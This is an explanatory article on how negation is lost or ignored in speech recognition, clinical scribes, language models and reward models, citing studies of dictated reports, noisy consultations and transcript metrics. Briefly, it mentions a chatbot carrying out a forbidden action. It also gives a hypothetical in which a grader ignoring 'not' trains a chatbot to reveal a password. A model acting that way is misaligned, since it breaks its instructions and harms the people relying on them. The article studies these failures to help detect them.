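# Lost and ignored negation in speech recognition, language models and reward models

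## What a polarity flip is

A polarity flip is an error that reverses what a sentence asserts or commands. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a test of medical note-taking software on simulated consultations. A patient said, "I don't see that larger circular rash". When the researchers mixed noise into the recording, the transcript dropped "don't" but kept the words around it, so it recorded a symptom that the patient had denied.

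Such errors also occur outside speech recognition. A translation program can leave out a "not", and a chatbot can carry out an action that its instructions forbade. Less obviously, every word can be correct while the scores that engineers use to train a model reward what they should punish. These errors have many chances to occur because negation is common. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts that found it in over 28% of sentences in English books and 27% of those in conversation, but only about 9% of those in Wikipedia.

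### Polarity, cue and scope

Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something, or whether an instruction commands or forbids an action. "The door is open" and "The door isn't open" differ in polarity, and so do "Delete the backups" and "Don't delete the backups".

A negation cue is the word, phrase or part of a word that does the negating. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models (2024)* reports that "not" makes up 57% of all cue occurrences and "no" 21%. In speech "not" often shrinks to "n't", so "can" and "can't" may differ by a single consonant. Other cues are whole words such as "never" and "without", or short phrases such as "no longer". A cue can also be a prefix or suffix, like the "un-" of "unsafe" or the "-less" of "careless". Of the 214 cues Tan and Blanco assembled, 167 were prefixes or suffixes. Matching letters is not enough to identify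 these, because "atypical" begins with a negating "a-" but "attention" does not. Some verbs also negate through their meaning alone, as "denies" does in the doctor's note "patient denies fever". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, by Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, calls this implicit negation and lists "refuse", "deny" and "lack" among its examples.

Scope is the part of the sentence or text that a cue applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, mark it with brackets, as in "I do not [call customer service often]". Here "not" denies the whole bracketed phrase, including "often", so the speaker may well call now and then. Small differences in scope can matter a great deal in instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) contrasts "You cannot go", which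 forbids going, with "You can [not go]", which permits staying away.

One cue can negate a whole list. In "No fever, chills or cough", "no" denies three symptoms, and a transcript that drops it affirms all three. In "No fever but a bad cough", the scope of the negation ends at "but". Software that extends the scope past "but" will miss the cough, and software that ends it after "fever" in the first example will wrongly record chills and a cough. Word order doesn't always determine the scope. People who say "All that glitters is not gold" mean that some glittering things are not gold, but the words can also mean that none of them are.

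Logicians distinguish two kinds of opposite: contradictories, of which exactly one is true, and contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. The contradictory of "Socrates is wise" is "Socrates isn't wise", while "Socrates is unwise" is a contrary, since a man may be neither wise nor unwise. Dropping "not" turns a sentence into its contradictory, while dropping "un-" may turn it only into a contrary. Both are polarity flips, because the output affirms the quality that the input denied. Translating "isn't wise" as "unwise" overstates the denial but isn't a polarity flip.

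### The systems in which flips occur

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) programs convert speech into text by outputting the sequence of words they score as most probable for the audio. The transcript often goes straight into another program. Jiang and colleagues, for example, passed theirs to a language model, which filled in a structured clinical note. The second program receives the text but not the audio.

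A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most current ones estimate which word or word fragment comes next, and a chatbot produces its replies by doing this repeatedly. Some older models, such as BERT, instead fill in a blank in the middle of a sentence. Both kinds process "not" like any other word, with no built-in rule of logic for it, and must learn from examples how it should change a prediction.

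In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Given the premise "The man has no rash", the hypothesis "The man has a rash" is a contradiction, "The man has no rash on his arm" is an entailment, and "The man has a fever" is neutral. Researchers use NLI to test language understanding, and developers also use NLI models within other systems, for example to check whether a summary agrees with its source.

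A reward model scores the outputs of another model. Developers usually train it on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one, then use its scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several drafts. Only the order of the scores matters when picking a draft, so multiplying every score by −1 would lead to the worst draft being picked.

### Lost negation, ignored negation and sign errors

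A negation is lost when a cue in the source never reaches the system that must act on it. In the rash example, the language model that writes the clinical note receives "I see a rash" and records a rash, which is correct given that input. A better language model would not help much unless something else in the conversation made the rash implausible.

In an ignored negation, the cue is in the input but does not change the output as it should. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?"

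A sign error is a score or training signal that rewards the opposite of what its designers intended. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a chatbot from insulting people and writes a program to give each insulting reply a score of −1, but leaves out the minus sign. Training then pushes the chatbot towards insults, and more training strengthens the effect. This can happen even if every sentence in the data is accurate and no program has mishandled the word "not".

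Checking the failing system's input is enough to tell a lost negation from an ignored one. If the cue is missing from the input, the fault lies upstream. One failure can also cause another. Suppose a language model grades a chatbot's replies during training under the rule "Prefer replies that do not reveal the password". If the grader ignores the "not", it rewards the chatbot for revealing the password, so the ignored negation causes a sign error in the training.

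A flip can also run from affirmative to negative. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz et al., 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". The transcript has gained a negation cue, and a patient who needs attention appears not to need it. As with a lost negation, the next program in the pipeline can't detect the error from that sentence alone.

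### Errors that change meaning without reversing it

Many serious errors are not polarity flips. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a transcript in which "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty". Jiang and colleagues report a patient who could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless, but only three or four steps in the noisy transcript. In another of their examples, two hours of intense pain becomes two days.

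The wrong sentence in each of these pairs is incompatible with the right one, so a logician could call them contraries. They aren't flips, because the polarity stays the same. The patient still affirms that there was pain, and only its duration is wrong. The mistake about the stairs could do more damage than many a lost "not", but a lost "not" is often harder to spot. A number can go wrong in many ways, and some of the results are obviously absurd, such as a departure at fifty o'clock. Polarity has only two values, so an error produces the opposite, which is usually an ordinary sentence. Nothing in "I see a rash", for example, suggests that a word is missing.

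Antonym swaps are a borderline case. If "raise the dose" comes out as "lower the dose", the output means the opposite of the input, although neither sentence contains a negation cue. Petcu and colleagues include such pairs in their taxonomy as contrasting negation. The error has the effect of a polarity flip, but a check that only looks for missing cues will miss it.

Not all researchers who study translation errors make these distinctions. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection (2026)*, an English–Greek study, has separate categories for negation, numbers, named entities and units. Its negation category covers changes to "the polarity or truth conditions of the sentence", which is broader than a flip, since a wrong number also changes the truth conditions. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, ask only whether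 a translation contains a meaning-critical error. That suits a program meant to flag errors, but a detector could miss every reversed sentence and still score well if reversals were a small share of the errors.

### What word error rate measures

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with a correct reference text and counts the words that it must substitute, delete or insert to get from the reference to the transcript:

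WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference. The transcript "I see a rash" omits one of the five words in the reference "I don't see a rash", so D is 1, S and I are 0, and the WER is 1/5, or 20%.

That error rate is rightly alarming, but nobody evaluates a recogniser on one short sentence. If the same sentence appears in a 200-word note that is otherwise transcribed perfectly, the WER is 1/200, or 0.5%. Omitting one "um" from a note of that length also gives 0.5%. Omitting ten gives 5%, ten times the WER of the note that falsely reports a rash, even though the missing "um"s mislead nobody.

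Averaging over many notes dilutes the flip further. Jiang and colleagues, like most researchers, add up the errors in all the recordings and divide by the total number of words. If ten notes of 200 words each contain 100 word errors, one of which is a lost "not", the WER is 5% and the flip contributes 0.05 percentage points. If the developers remove twenty harmless errors, the WER falls to 4%, but the flip is still there. They could also introduce a second flip and report nearly the same improvement. The formula gives every word the same weight, but a negation cue is typically one short word on which the meaning of several others depends.

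Jiang and colleagues also compute a negation error rate, the percentage of dialogues in which at least one clinically relevant item has changed its negation status, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". If the lost "not" in the ten notes above concerned a symptom, this rate would be 10%, while the same error adds 0.05 points to the WER. A dialogue with five flips counts the same as a dialogue with one, and a long conversation has more chances for a flip than a short one. Still, the rate rises when flips become more frequent, while WER may hardly change. This matters for [errors in real clinical transcripts], where the two measures can diverge.

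### Minimal pairs

To test whether a system responds to negation, researchers use minimal pairs: two inputs that differ only in the negation. Yoon and colleagues built theirs by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into existing questions. They gave the model each version separately and kept only the pairs in which it had answered the original question correctly, because a model that gets the capital of Spain wrong may fail the negated question for reasons unrelated to negation. They then checked whether the answer changed and whether the new answer was of the right type. "Paris" is an acceptable answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", while "bicycle" is technically true but suggests that the model is no longer answering a question about cities.

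A change of answer is weaker evidence than it may seem, since a model that answered at random would change its answers too. Petcu and colleagues use a stricter design for search. In one pair of queries, the first asks which wavelengths of light chlorophyll in green plants absorbs, and the second asks which it does not absorb. Each query has one matching document. The system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. A system that ignored "not" entirely would produce the same ranking for both queries and get exactly one right in every pair. It would score 50% if the researchers counted queries and zero if they counted pairs.

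Written pairs of this kind test for ignored negation. They cannot reveal lost negation, because the researcher gives the system the negation cue in writing. Detecting a lost cue requires comparing the transcript with the recording. Written pairs can also expose a sign error. A researcher can give a reward model two replies that differ only in a "not", one plainly right and one plainly wrong, and check which scores higher.

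## "One" and "none" in dictated radiology reports

In German, "keine Fraktur" means "no fracture" and "eine Fraktur" means "a fracture", so speech recognition software that misses the "k" reverses the finding. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) found in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining of the report* that senior radiologists at University Hospital Basel changed "eine" and "keine" more often than any other words in their residents' reports.

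The residents, doctors training as radiologists, dictated each report to a speech recognition program, went over the case with a senior colleague and corrected the text. A staff radiologist then edited and signed it. The hospital's software compared the resident's corrected version with the signed one and logged every word the staff radiologist added or deleted. Vosshenrich and colleagues analysed these logs for 78,625 reports from September 2017 to December 2018, counting inflected forms such as "keinen" together with "keine".

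Staff radiologists changed about four words in an average 131-word report. They changed "none" (keine) 0.117 times per report, or about once in nine reports, and "one" (eine) 0.097 times. "Right" and "left" came next, at 0.074 and 0.072.

### What the Basel counts include

These are counts of edits, many of which did not correct a flip. A staff radiologist might add "keine" because the resident had forgotten to mention that there was no bleeding, or delete it while moving a sentence to another part of the report. The resident might also have overlooked a fracture, in which case the software had correctly transcribed a wrong statement. "Eine" also means "a" in German, so some edits to it may be only rewording.

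Vosshenrich and colleagues think that misrecognition caused a large share of the changes to "one" and "none", because the words sound alike, but they did not check this against recordings. Correcting "eine" to "keine", or the reverse, deletes one word and adds the other, so each such correction appears once in the count for "one". There were therefore at most 0.097 of these corrections per report, and probably far fewer. The counts leave out any mix-up of the two words that the resident fixed before the comparison began or that the staff radiologist overlooked.

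Two of the hospital's sections used structured templates, which list the organs and fill in normal findings in advance. Staff radiologists made 0.2 changes per report to the findings in those sections, against 2.0 in the sections that reported in prose. Vosshenrich and colleagues conclude that templates reduce errors overall but do not affect the most common ones. For "none", their counts support this only as a share of the words staff added to the findings, which was similar in body imaging, which used templates, and in neuroradiology, which didn't. Staff added far fewer words of any kind in body imaging, so they added "none" about nine times per 1,000 reports, against more than 45 times in neuroradiology. Templates may not explain the whole difference, since neuroradiologists edited everything more heavily.

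In any case, the templates covered only the findings. Residents in every section dictated the impression, the summary that guides the referring doctor, as ordinary prose. About 70% of the added "none"s were in the impression.

### Why recognisers lose short words

A speech recogniser weighs two kinds of evidence: how well a sequence of words fits the sound, and how probable that sequence is in the language. In the traditional design, separate models supply the two probabilities and the program multiplies them:

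P(words | audio) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words)

Suppose a speaker swallows the "k" of "keine", so that the audio is only twice as probable under "keine" as under "eine". If the surrounding words make "eine" three times as probable as "keine", the combined odds are three to two for "eine", and the system chooses it. With a clearly spoken "k", the audio might be a hundred times as probable under "keine", and the surrounding words would hardly matter. Newer systems use a single network instead of the separate models, but they too learn from their training transcripts which word sequences are likely.

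Short grammatical words are often hard to recognize from sound alone because speakers tend not to stress them. In casual speech, a pronoun may shrink to a single vowel. The software then relies on which wording is most probable, so it can add a negation as well as remove one. In an example from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a doctor dictated "There is distal biliary obstruction observed", and the software inserted "no" before "distal", perhaps because "there is no" is such a common opening in medical notes.

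Human transcribers lose short words too. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft compared their recogniser with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. The error rates were 5.8% for the machine and 5.9% for the professionals on calls between strangers, and 11.0% and 11.3% on calls between friends and family. Short function words (grammatical words such as "I", "it" and "is") dominated the deletions and insertions of both. The transcribers' most common error was leaving out "I".

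*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) looks more closely at the same transcripts. None of its lists of the ten most frequent errors, for people or for the machine, includes a negation word. This is only weak evidence that negations survive, because the lists rank words by number of errors, so a very common word like "it" will rank above "not" even if transcribers lose both at the same rate. A lost "n't" is also harder to see in these lists, because they count "didn't" becoming "did" and "can't" becoming "can" as separate substitutions.

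The machine's one characteristic error was to transcribe a hesitation such as "uh" as an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh". In a medical interview, that could turn a pause into a yes. Short answers remain difficult. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of clinical speech recognition, reports that systems mishandled more than 94% of "yes/no" cues.

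The most recent detailed evidence comes from *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026). The researchers ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's widely used Whisper recogniser, on five-minute samples of conversation from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. The recordings were clean, but about 10% of the transcribed content was still wrong. Function words made up 55.6% of the deletions, though they also make up a large part of ordinary speech. When the program got a function word wrong, it deleted the word in nearly half of cases, compared with about a quarter for content words such as nouns and verbs. In the remaining cases, it substituted something else.

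Harrington and colleagues did not count negations separately, but their examples include errors that added one. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". One speaker's "I were like- just messing about" became "I don't like just messing about", which is closer to standard grammar but means something quite different. Just over a quarter of all substitutions made sense and sounded similar to the original but changed the meaning.

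CrisperWhisper also gave no warning when speech was unclear. In the 69 places where the researchers could not make out what the speaker had said, it printed a guess in 57 and skipped the other 12.

### How much human proofreading catches

Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. Professional transcriptionists edited the speech recognition software's output, and the doctors then reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own transcripts from the recordings and compared every version of the notes with these transcripts. Two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly affect the patient's care.

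| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| Edited by a transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed over 90% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors then removed about half of those that remained. Many hospitals have since been moving to systems in which doctors dictate straight into the record and do all the correcting themselves. There is reason to doubt that they will read carefully, because 16 of the 217 signed notes still contained the conspicuous rows of question marks that transcriptionists use to mark inaudible words for the doctor to fill in.

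Less obvious errors also went uncorrected. One doctor prescribed oxycodone, a strong painkiller, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it. A missing "no" can be overlooked in the same way, although dropping "PRN" didn't reverse the prescription's meaning.

It is unknown how many flips went unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues grouped negations with other short common words as "stop words", and acknowledge that this may have hidden how often negation errors occurred.

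A much larger audit at the Mayo Clinic has a similar gap. For *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* (Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, 2015), medical transcriptionists proofread 213,977 reports that radiologists had already edited and signed. They found errors in 9.7% of the reports and "material" errors in 1.9%. The other categories were spelling errors and words wrongly inserted or omitted; there was none for negation. Material errors were meant to be those that changed the report's interpretation, but the transcriptionists' working test was whether they could readily determine the intended meaning. A report that says "fracture" where the radiologist said "no fracture" has a clear meaning, so the error could easily pass this test and be left out of the 1.9%.

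Listening to the recording again may not reveal an error, because a reader who has seen a transcript tends to hear the words in it. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting the program's output, and despite their phonetic training they missed several errors in the early rounds. In a pilot study by Harrington and a colleague, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong pronouns and place names, even though the audio was good.

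Malpractice claims show that dictation errors can injure patients, but they provide little evidence about negation. Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Trends*, found nine cases among some 51,000 closed claims in which errors in automatically transcribed dictation had contributed to harm, too few to estimate how often any particular type of error does so. The large awards described in *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* involved errors in numbers. In one case, a patient died after a discharge summary listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8, and the court awarded the family $140 million.

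### Language models as proofreaders

A language model might proofread reports when doctors are too busy to do it. Schmidt, Seah and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 for Detection of Speech Recognition Errors in Radiology Reports*, tested five models on 3,233 reports of CT and MRI scans. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4, found every clinically significant error that radiologists had found, and about 77% of the errors it flagged as significant were real. But the radiologists' list served as the answer key, so the model could have missed a flip that they also missed and still received a perfect score.

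Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, measured negation separately. They had GPT-4 plant errors in real and invented chest X-ray reports. In a typical negation error, the findings describe a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the impression states there is none. GPT-4 did not plant these errors reliably. Two experts checked 48 supposed negation errors and accepted only 30. In most of the other 18, GPT-4 had left a finding out of the impression instead of contradicting it.

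The best model for proofreading, across all error types combined, was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that the researchers had trained further on such reports. It caught 68.8% of the negation errors, and 87.3% of its negation flags were correct. An 8-billion-parameter version trained in the same way did better on negation. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was 0.803, compared with 0.769 for the larger model.

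Performance on negation was much worse in ordinary hospital reports. Sun and colleagues ran the larger Llama model and GPT-4 on 55,339 of them and kept the 606 in which both models had detected the same type of error. Two radiologists then reviewed 50 flags of each type. Both confirmed 42 of the 50 flags for transcription errors, such as misspelt or garbled terms, but only 12 of the 50 for negation. At least one confirmed 31 of the negation flags, so they disagreed about 19, which suggests that even experts often can't agree on whether a report contradicts itself.

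Errors are hard to flag reliably partly because they are rare. Suppose one report in 100 contains a flip, and a proofreader catches 69% of the flips but also flags 5% of the correct reports. In 10,000 reports, it will catch 69 flips and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight will be right. To reduce false alarms, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, put 1,000 reports through a three-pass procedure. It cut the number of reports a person had to review from 192 to 88 and more than doubled precision, without making the system worse at finding errors.

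Later tests give mixed results, and their overall figures combine many kinds of error. *RadCLARE* (2025) describes a specialised model for Chinese reports that detected 437 of 506 errors. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 detected 84.4% of errors when its prompt included examples and 60.9% when it didn't. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 1,024 reports and gave the models no examples. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, detected 66.5% and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. GPT-4.1 did better on diagnostic inconsistencies, such as an impression that conflicts with the findings, detecting 71% to 89% depending on the type of scan.

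Newer models will probably catch more of these conflicts, but if a report mentions the fracture only once, nothing else in it contradicts "eine Fraktur".

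## Clinical conversations recorded in noise

A doctor who dictates a report speaks with the software in mind and can read the result at once. An ambient AI scribe records the consultation itself, along with noise from the ventilation and any voices from the corridor. It transcribes the recording and passes the text to a language model, which drafts the clinical note. The doctor may check only this draft and never see the transcript.

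Jiang and colleagues, whose experiment produced the rash transcript with the missing "don't", measured how noise affects such a system. They used 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of audio. Whisper-large-v3, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed each consultation, and the language model Qwen3-235B turned the transcript into a structured note.

The researchers ran every recording through the system clean, and then with two kinds of noise at three levels each. One kind was steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and the other was background speech. The software's settings stayed the same throughout, with no random choice of words, so any difference between two notes on the same consultation came from the noise. Its level is given as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

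SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At 15 dB the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise, at 10 dB ten times, and at 5 dB about three times.

### How noise affected negations

Jiang and colleagues computed the negation error rate, which is the share of dialogues in which at least one clinical finding changed its negation status. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to grade the notes. GPT-5.2 listed the facts in each consultation, physicians corrected the lists, and GPT-5.2 then scored every note from 1 to 5 against the corrected lists. A note was unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, meaning it had at least one major error that could plausibly increase the risk to the patient. The counts below are calculated from the percentages.

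| Recording | WER | Dialogues with a negation error | Dialogues with an unsafe note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | 52 (19.12%) | 37 (13.60%) |
| Steady noise, 15 dB | 17.25% | 55 (20.22%) | 74 (27.21%) |
| Steady noise, 10 dB | 18.02% | 71 (26.10%) | 70 (25.74%) |
| Steady noise, 5 dB | 20.63% | 108 (39.71%) | 110 (40.44%) |
| Background speech, 5 dB | 54.68% | 139 (51.10%) | 249 (91.54%) |

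With the faintest steady noise, the number of unsafe notes doubled, although the WER rose by only 0.71 percentage points. The small rise in WER would not have revealed the problem, and neither would the urgency rating in the note, which matched the rating from the clean recording in 93% of cases.

Lost negations probably explain little of the doubling. At that noise level, only three more dialogues had a negation error than on clean audio, while 37 more had an unsafe note. Wrong numbers and invented symptoms can also make a note unsafe. In 120 dialogues, the faint noise led the language model to add a safety-critical item, such as a warning sign, that was in neither the physicians' list nor the note from the clean recording.

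The evidence on negation is stronger at 5 dB, where steady noise raised the WER by a quarter but doubled the number of dialogues with a negation error. The software inserted slightly fewer extra words than it did on clean audio, so the additional errors were all dropped or replaced words. Unstressed words such as "don't" are easily lost this way, for the same reasons as in dictation.

Background speech differs because it also adds words to the transcript. In one consultation about an aching ankle, the noisy transcript continued, "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." A stray sentence can affirm a symptom that the patient denied elsewhere. Even at 15 dB, background speech produced negation errors in 95 dialogues and unsafe notes in 182.

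The rate of 51.10% does not mean that the software reversed half of all negations. These consultations last more than eleven minutes on average and may contain dozens of findings, and one changed finding is enough for a dialogue to count. If a dialogue contains n findings and each flips independently with probability p, then:

Share of dialogues with at least one flip = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Assuming 20 findings per dialogue, about 1.1% of findings would flip on clean audio and about 3.5% with loud background speech. At the higher rate, a doctor would still encounter a flip in about half of consultations. Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they extracted the findings and their negation status. If they used an automatic tool, it would have added some errors.

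### Requiring a quotation for every claim

Filtering out noise before transcription can also remove faint speech sounds that the recogniser would have used, so it may not help. Jiang and colleagues tried a safeguard after transcription. The language model drafts the note and attaches a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant field. In a second pass, the model checks the draft against the transcript and may delete claims but not add any. A simple program then discards every quotation that doesn't appear exactly in the transcript and empties any high-stakes field that has no quotation left.

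At 5 dB, this reduced the number of unsafe notes from 249 to 193 with background speech and from 110 to 91 with steady noise. That still left 71% and 33% of notes unsafe, respectively. The researchers deliberately accepted that the notes may also be less complete.

The safeguard is designed to catch claims that the language model made up, but it can't catch a negation that was already lost in the transcript. If the transcript reads "I see that larger circular rash", the draft records a rash and quotes those words as evidence. The program finds the quotation in the transcript and keeps the false claim, because it treats the transcript as correct. The number of dialogues with a negation error stayed at 139 and 108 because the procedure doesn't change the transcript.

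Exact matching could even let an ignored negation through. Suppose the transcript correctly reads "I don't see that larger circular rash", but the language model records a rash and quotes "see that larger circular rash". Those words match the transcript exactly. The second pass might detect the "don't" just before them, and requiring every quotation to be a whole sentence would make it harder to miss. To expose a negation missing from the transcript, though, the note would have to link each claim to the recording, so that the doctor could hear what the patient said.

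### From the transcript to the note

A transcript error need not reach the note. A patient who denies a rash may add that their skin looks normal, and the language model can then infer that "I see a rash" is wrong. A flipped statement is presumably more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation repeats the fact. That may be common for symptoms a patient doesn't have, since a doctor who hears "no" usually moves on to the next question. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* (Latif, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating scribes by breaking notes down into single facts, because measures of the wording a note shares with a reference do not capture how well a scribe withstands transcription errors.

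A human interpreter can also lose a negation before the speech reaches the software. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three medical students acted out five consultations, playing a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking doctor and an interpreter. The scripts contained 20 deliberate interpreting errors. Two commercial scribes, tested in August 2025, carried 11 and 12 of them into their notes.

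The scribes could have done better, because the recordings contained the original words as well as the faulty interpretation. One scribe did note a patient's wheezing that the interpreter had left out. But the two scribes reproduced eight and ten of the ten errors in interpreting the patient, compared with three and two of the ten errors in interpreting the doctor. Rabotin and colleagues examined only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the software had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it and then used the English instead.

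In one scene, the patient said in Spanish that they did not hear well and sometimes had a ringing in the right ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe then turned this omission into a denial, writing that the patient had "no other hearing problems".

In another scene, both notes applied a patient's "No" too broadly. The doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient answered "No", and both notes recorded that the patient denied black stools too. Rabotin and colleagues counted unsupported denials like these as carried-over errors. Without these denials, the totals would be 9 and 11.

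In the same study, a doctor told a patient not to use a steroid cream for more than ten days, and the interpreter left out the limit. One note also omitted it, while the other included it, which the researchers counted as a success. But the note that included it could be the more misleading of the two, because the next doctor to read it would assume that the patient had received the warning.

Flips also occur in good recording conditions. For *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten pharmacists recorded simulated interviews about patients' medicines through smart glasses, mostly in good light and with little noise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the sound and video to fill in 2,160 fields across 100 test interviews, and got 98% of them right. In one of its 46 errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known".

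That error counts the same in the 98% as recording a tablet strength of 160 mg instead of 145 mg. It is hard to notice afterwards because "nil known" is an ordinary entry in an allergy field, whereas a blank would prompt a question. Menz and colleagues did not trace its cause. The model may have misheard the patient, or it may have heard the allergy correctly and written the wrong entry, and only the first would be a transcription error. One case in 100 interviews is also too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

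Accents also cause errors. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* describes a scribe that had trouble transcribing short function words and final sounds that affected negation in accented speech. In the notes, accents mostly led to missing information rather than false statements. Missing information can still be harmful, as the hearing example shows.

### What transcript measures detect

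Developers who want to reduce such errors need a measure that detects them. Ellis and colleagues compared 28 automatic measures of transcript quality with the judgement of two eye doctors. The doctors read 298 patient answers alongside the software's versions. The answers came from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and from mock general-practice consultations. The doctors rated whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They agreed on 79% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion.

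None of the measures correlated strongly with these ratings. WER had a rank correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best measure, which used a small NLI model to check whether each version entailed the other, reached 0.42.

Several of the measures rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In one mock consultation, the doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat" and then described a feeling in the lips. The software wrote "not so", which kept the negation but lost the word it applied to. The clinicians rated the impact as significant because a closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction, and the transcript no longer showed that the patient had denied it.

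Three embedding measures, BERTScore, SimCSE and SBERT, gave the transcript of this answer 0.97, 0.95 and 0.74 out of 1. The first two scores were high because they depended mostly on the other words in the 17-word answer, which were almost unchanged. When another patient's "been feeling fine" became "it's sitting fine", which the clinicians considered harmless, the same measures gave 0.89, 0.58 and 0.50. All 28 measures scored the harmless error as the worse one.

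Ellis and colleagues got better results by asking a language model to judge the clinical impact. They used an automatic procedure to refine the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the final instructions listed negation errors among the most serious. Gemini matched the agreed rating on 90% of 50 test answers, while the two clinicians' own first ratings matched it on 94% and 80%. With the same instructions, which the researchers had tuned for Gemini, GPT-5 averaged an F1 score of 0.56 across the three ratings, compared with Gemini's 0.83. GPT-5's lower score is a reason for some caution about the unsafe notes in the noise experiment, because GPT-5.2 graded those notes and Jiang and colleagues don't report having clinicians check its grades.

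Running a large language model on every transcript is slow and expensive. Lu and colleagues designed SITAR to grade errors by their consequences with a much smaller model. It has three levels of severity:

- Level 0 errors change only the wording.
- Level 1 errors change what the listener understands, but not the intended outcome.
- Level 2 errors change the outcome, such as what someone decides or does.

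The target score for a transcript is:

S = b + q/3

Here b is the severity of the worst error, from 0 to 2, and q depends on the number and severity of the other errors. Because q is always below 1, a hundred repeated words cannot outweigh one reversed instruction, though they easily can in WER. Large language models graded the training examples, and the small model learned to predict the scores. Lu and colleagues then rescaled these scores to between 0 and 1.

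One test passage contains the instruction "Do not send it to the client until I approve it." Changing this to "You can send it to the client before I approve it" gave a score of 0.76, while repeating the word "I" at the start of the passage gave 0.03. But the reversed version differs from the original in several words, so it is an easier test than a transcript in which only "not" has disappeared. The model's scores for the two lowest error levels also overlap. The middle half ran from 0.39 to 0.64 for single errors designed as level 1, and from 0.57 to 0.76 for those designed as level 2.

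Recognisers can rank differently on SITAR than on WER. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, a large version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 2.9%, compared with 4.0% for a small version of Whisper. But wav2vec 2.0 had a SITAR score of 0.13 and Whisper 0.10, where a lower score means the errors did less damage to the meaning.

Larger recognisers mostly did better on both measures. The SITAR score on LibriSpeech fell from 0.23 for the smallest Whisper model to 0.06 for the largest. These averages do not separate negation errors from other errors, and Whisper-large-v3 still produced negation errors in 19% of the clean consultations.

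### Detecting a word that is missing

All of these measures need a correct transcript for comparison, which a real consultation doesn't have. Many recognisers supply a confidence score for each word or segment they output, and a scribe could highlight the doubtful ones for the doctor. But a deleted word isn't in the output, so it gets no score. If the negation is deleted and the output is "I see a rash", all four words may rightly have high scores, because the patient did say them all.

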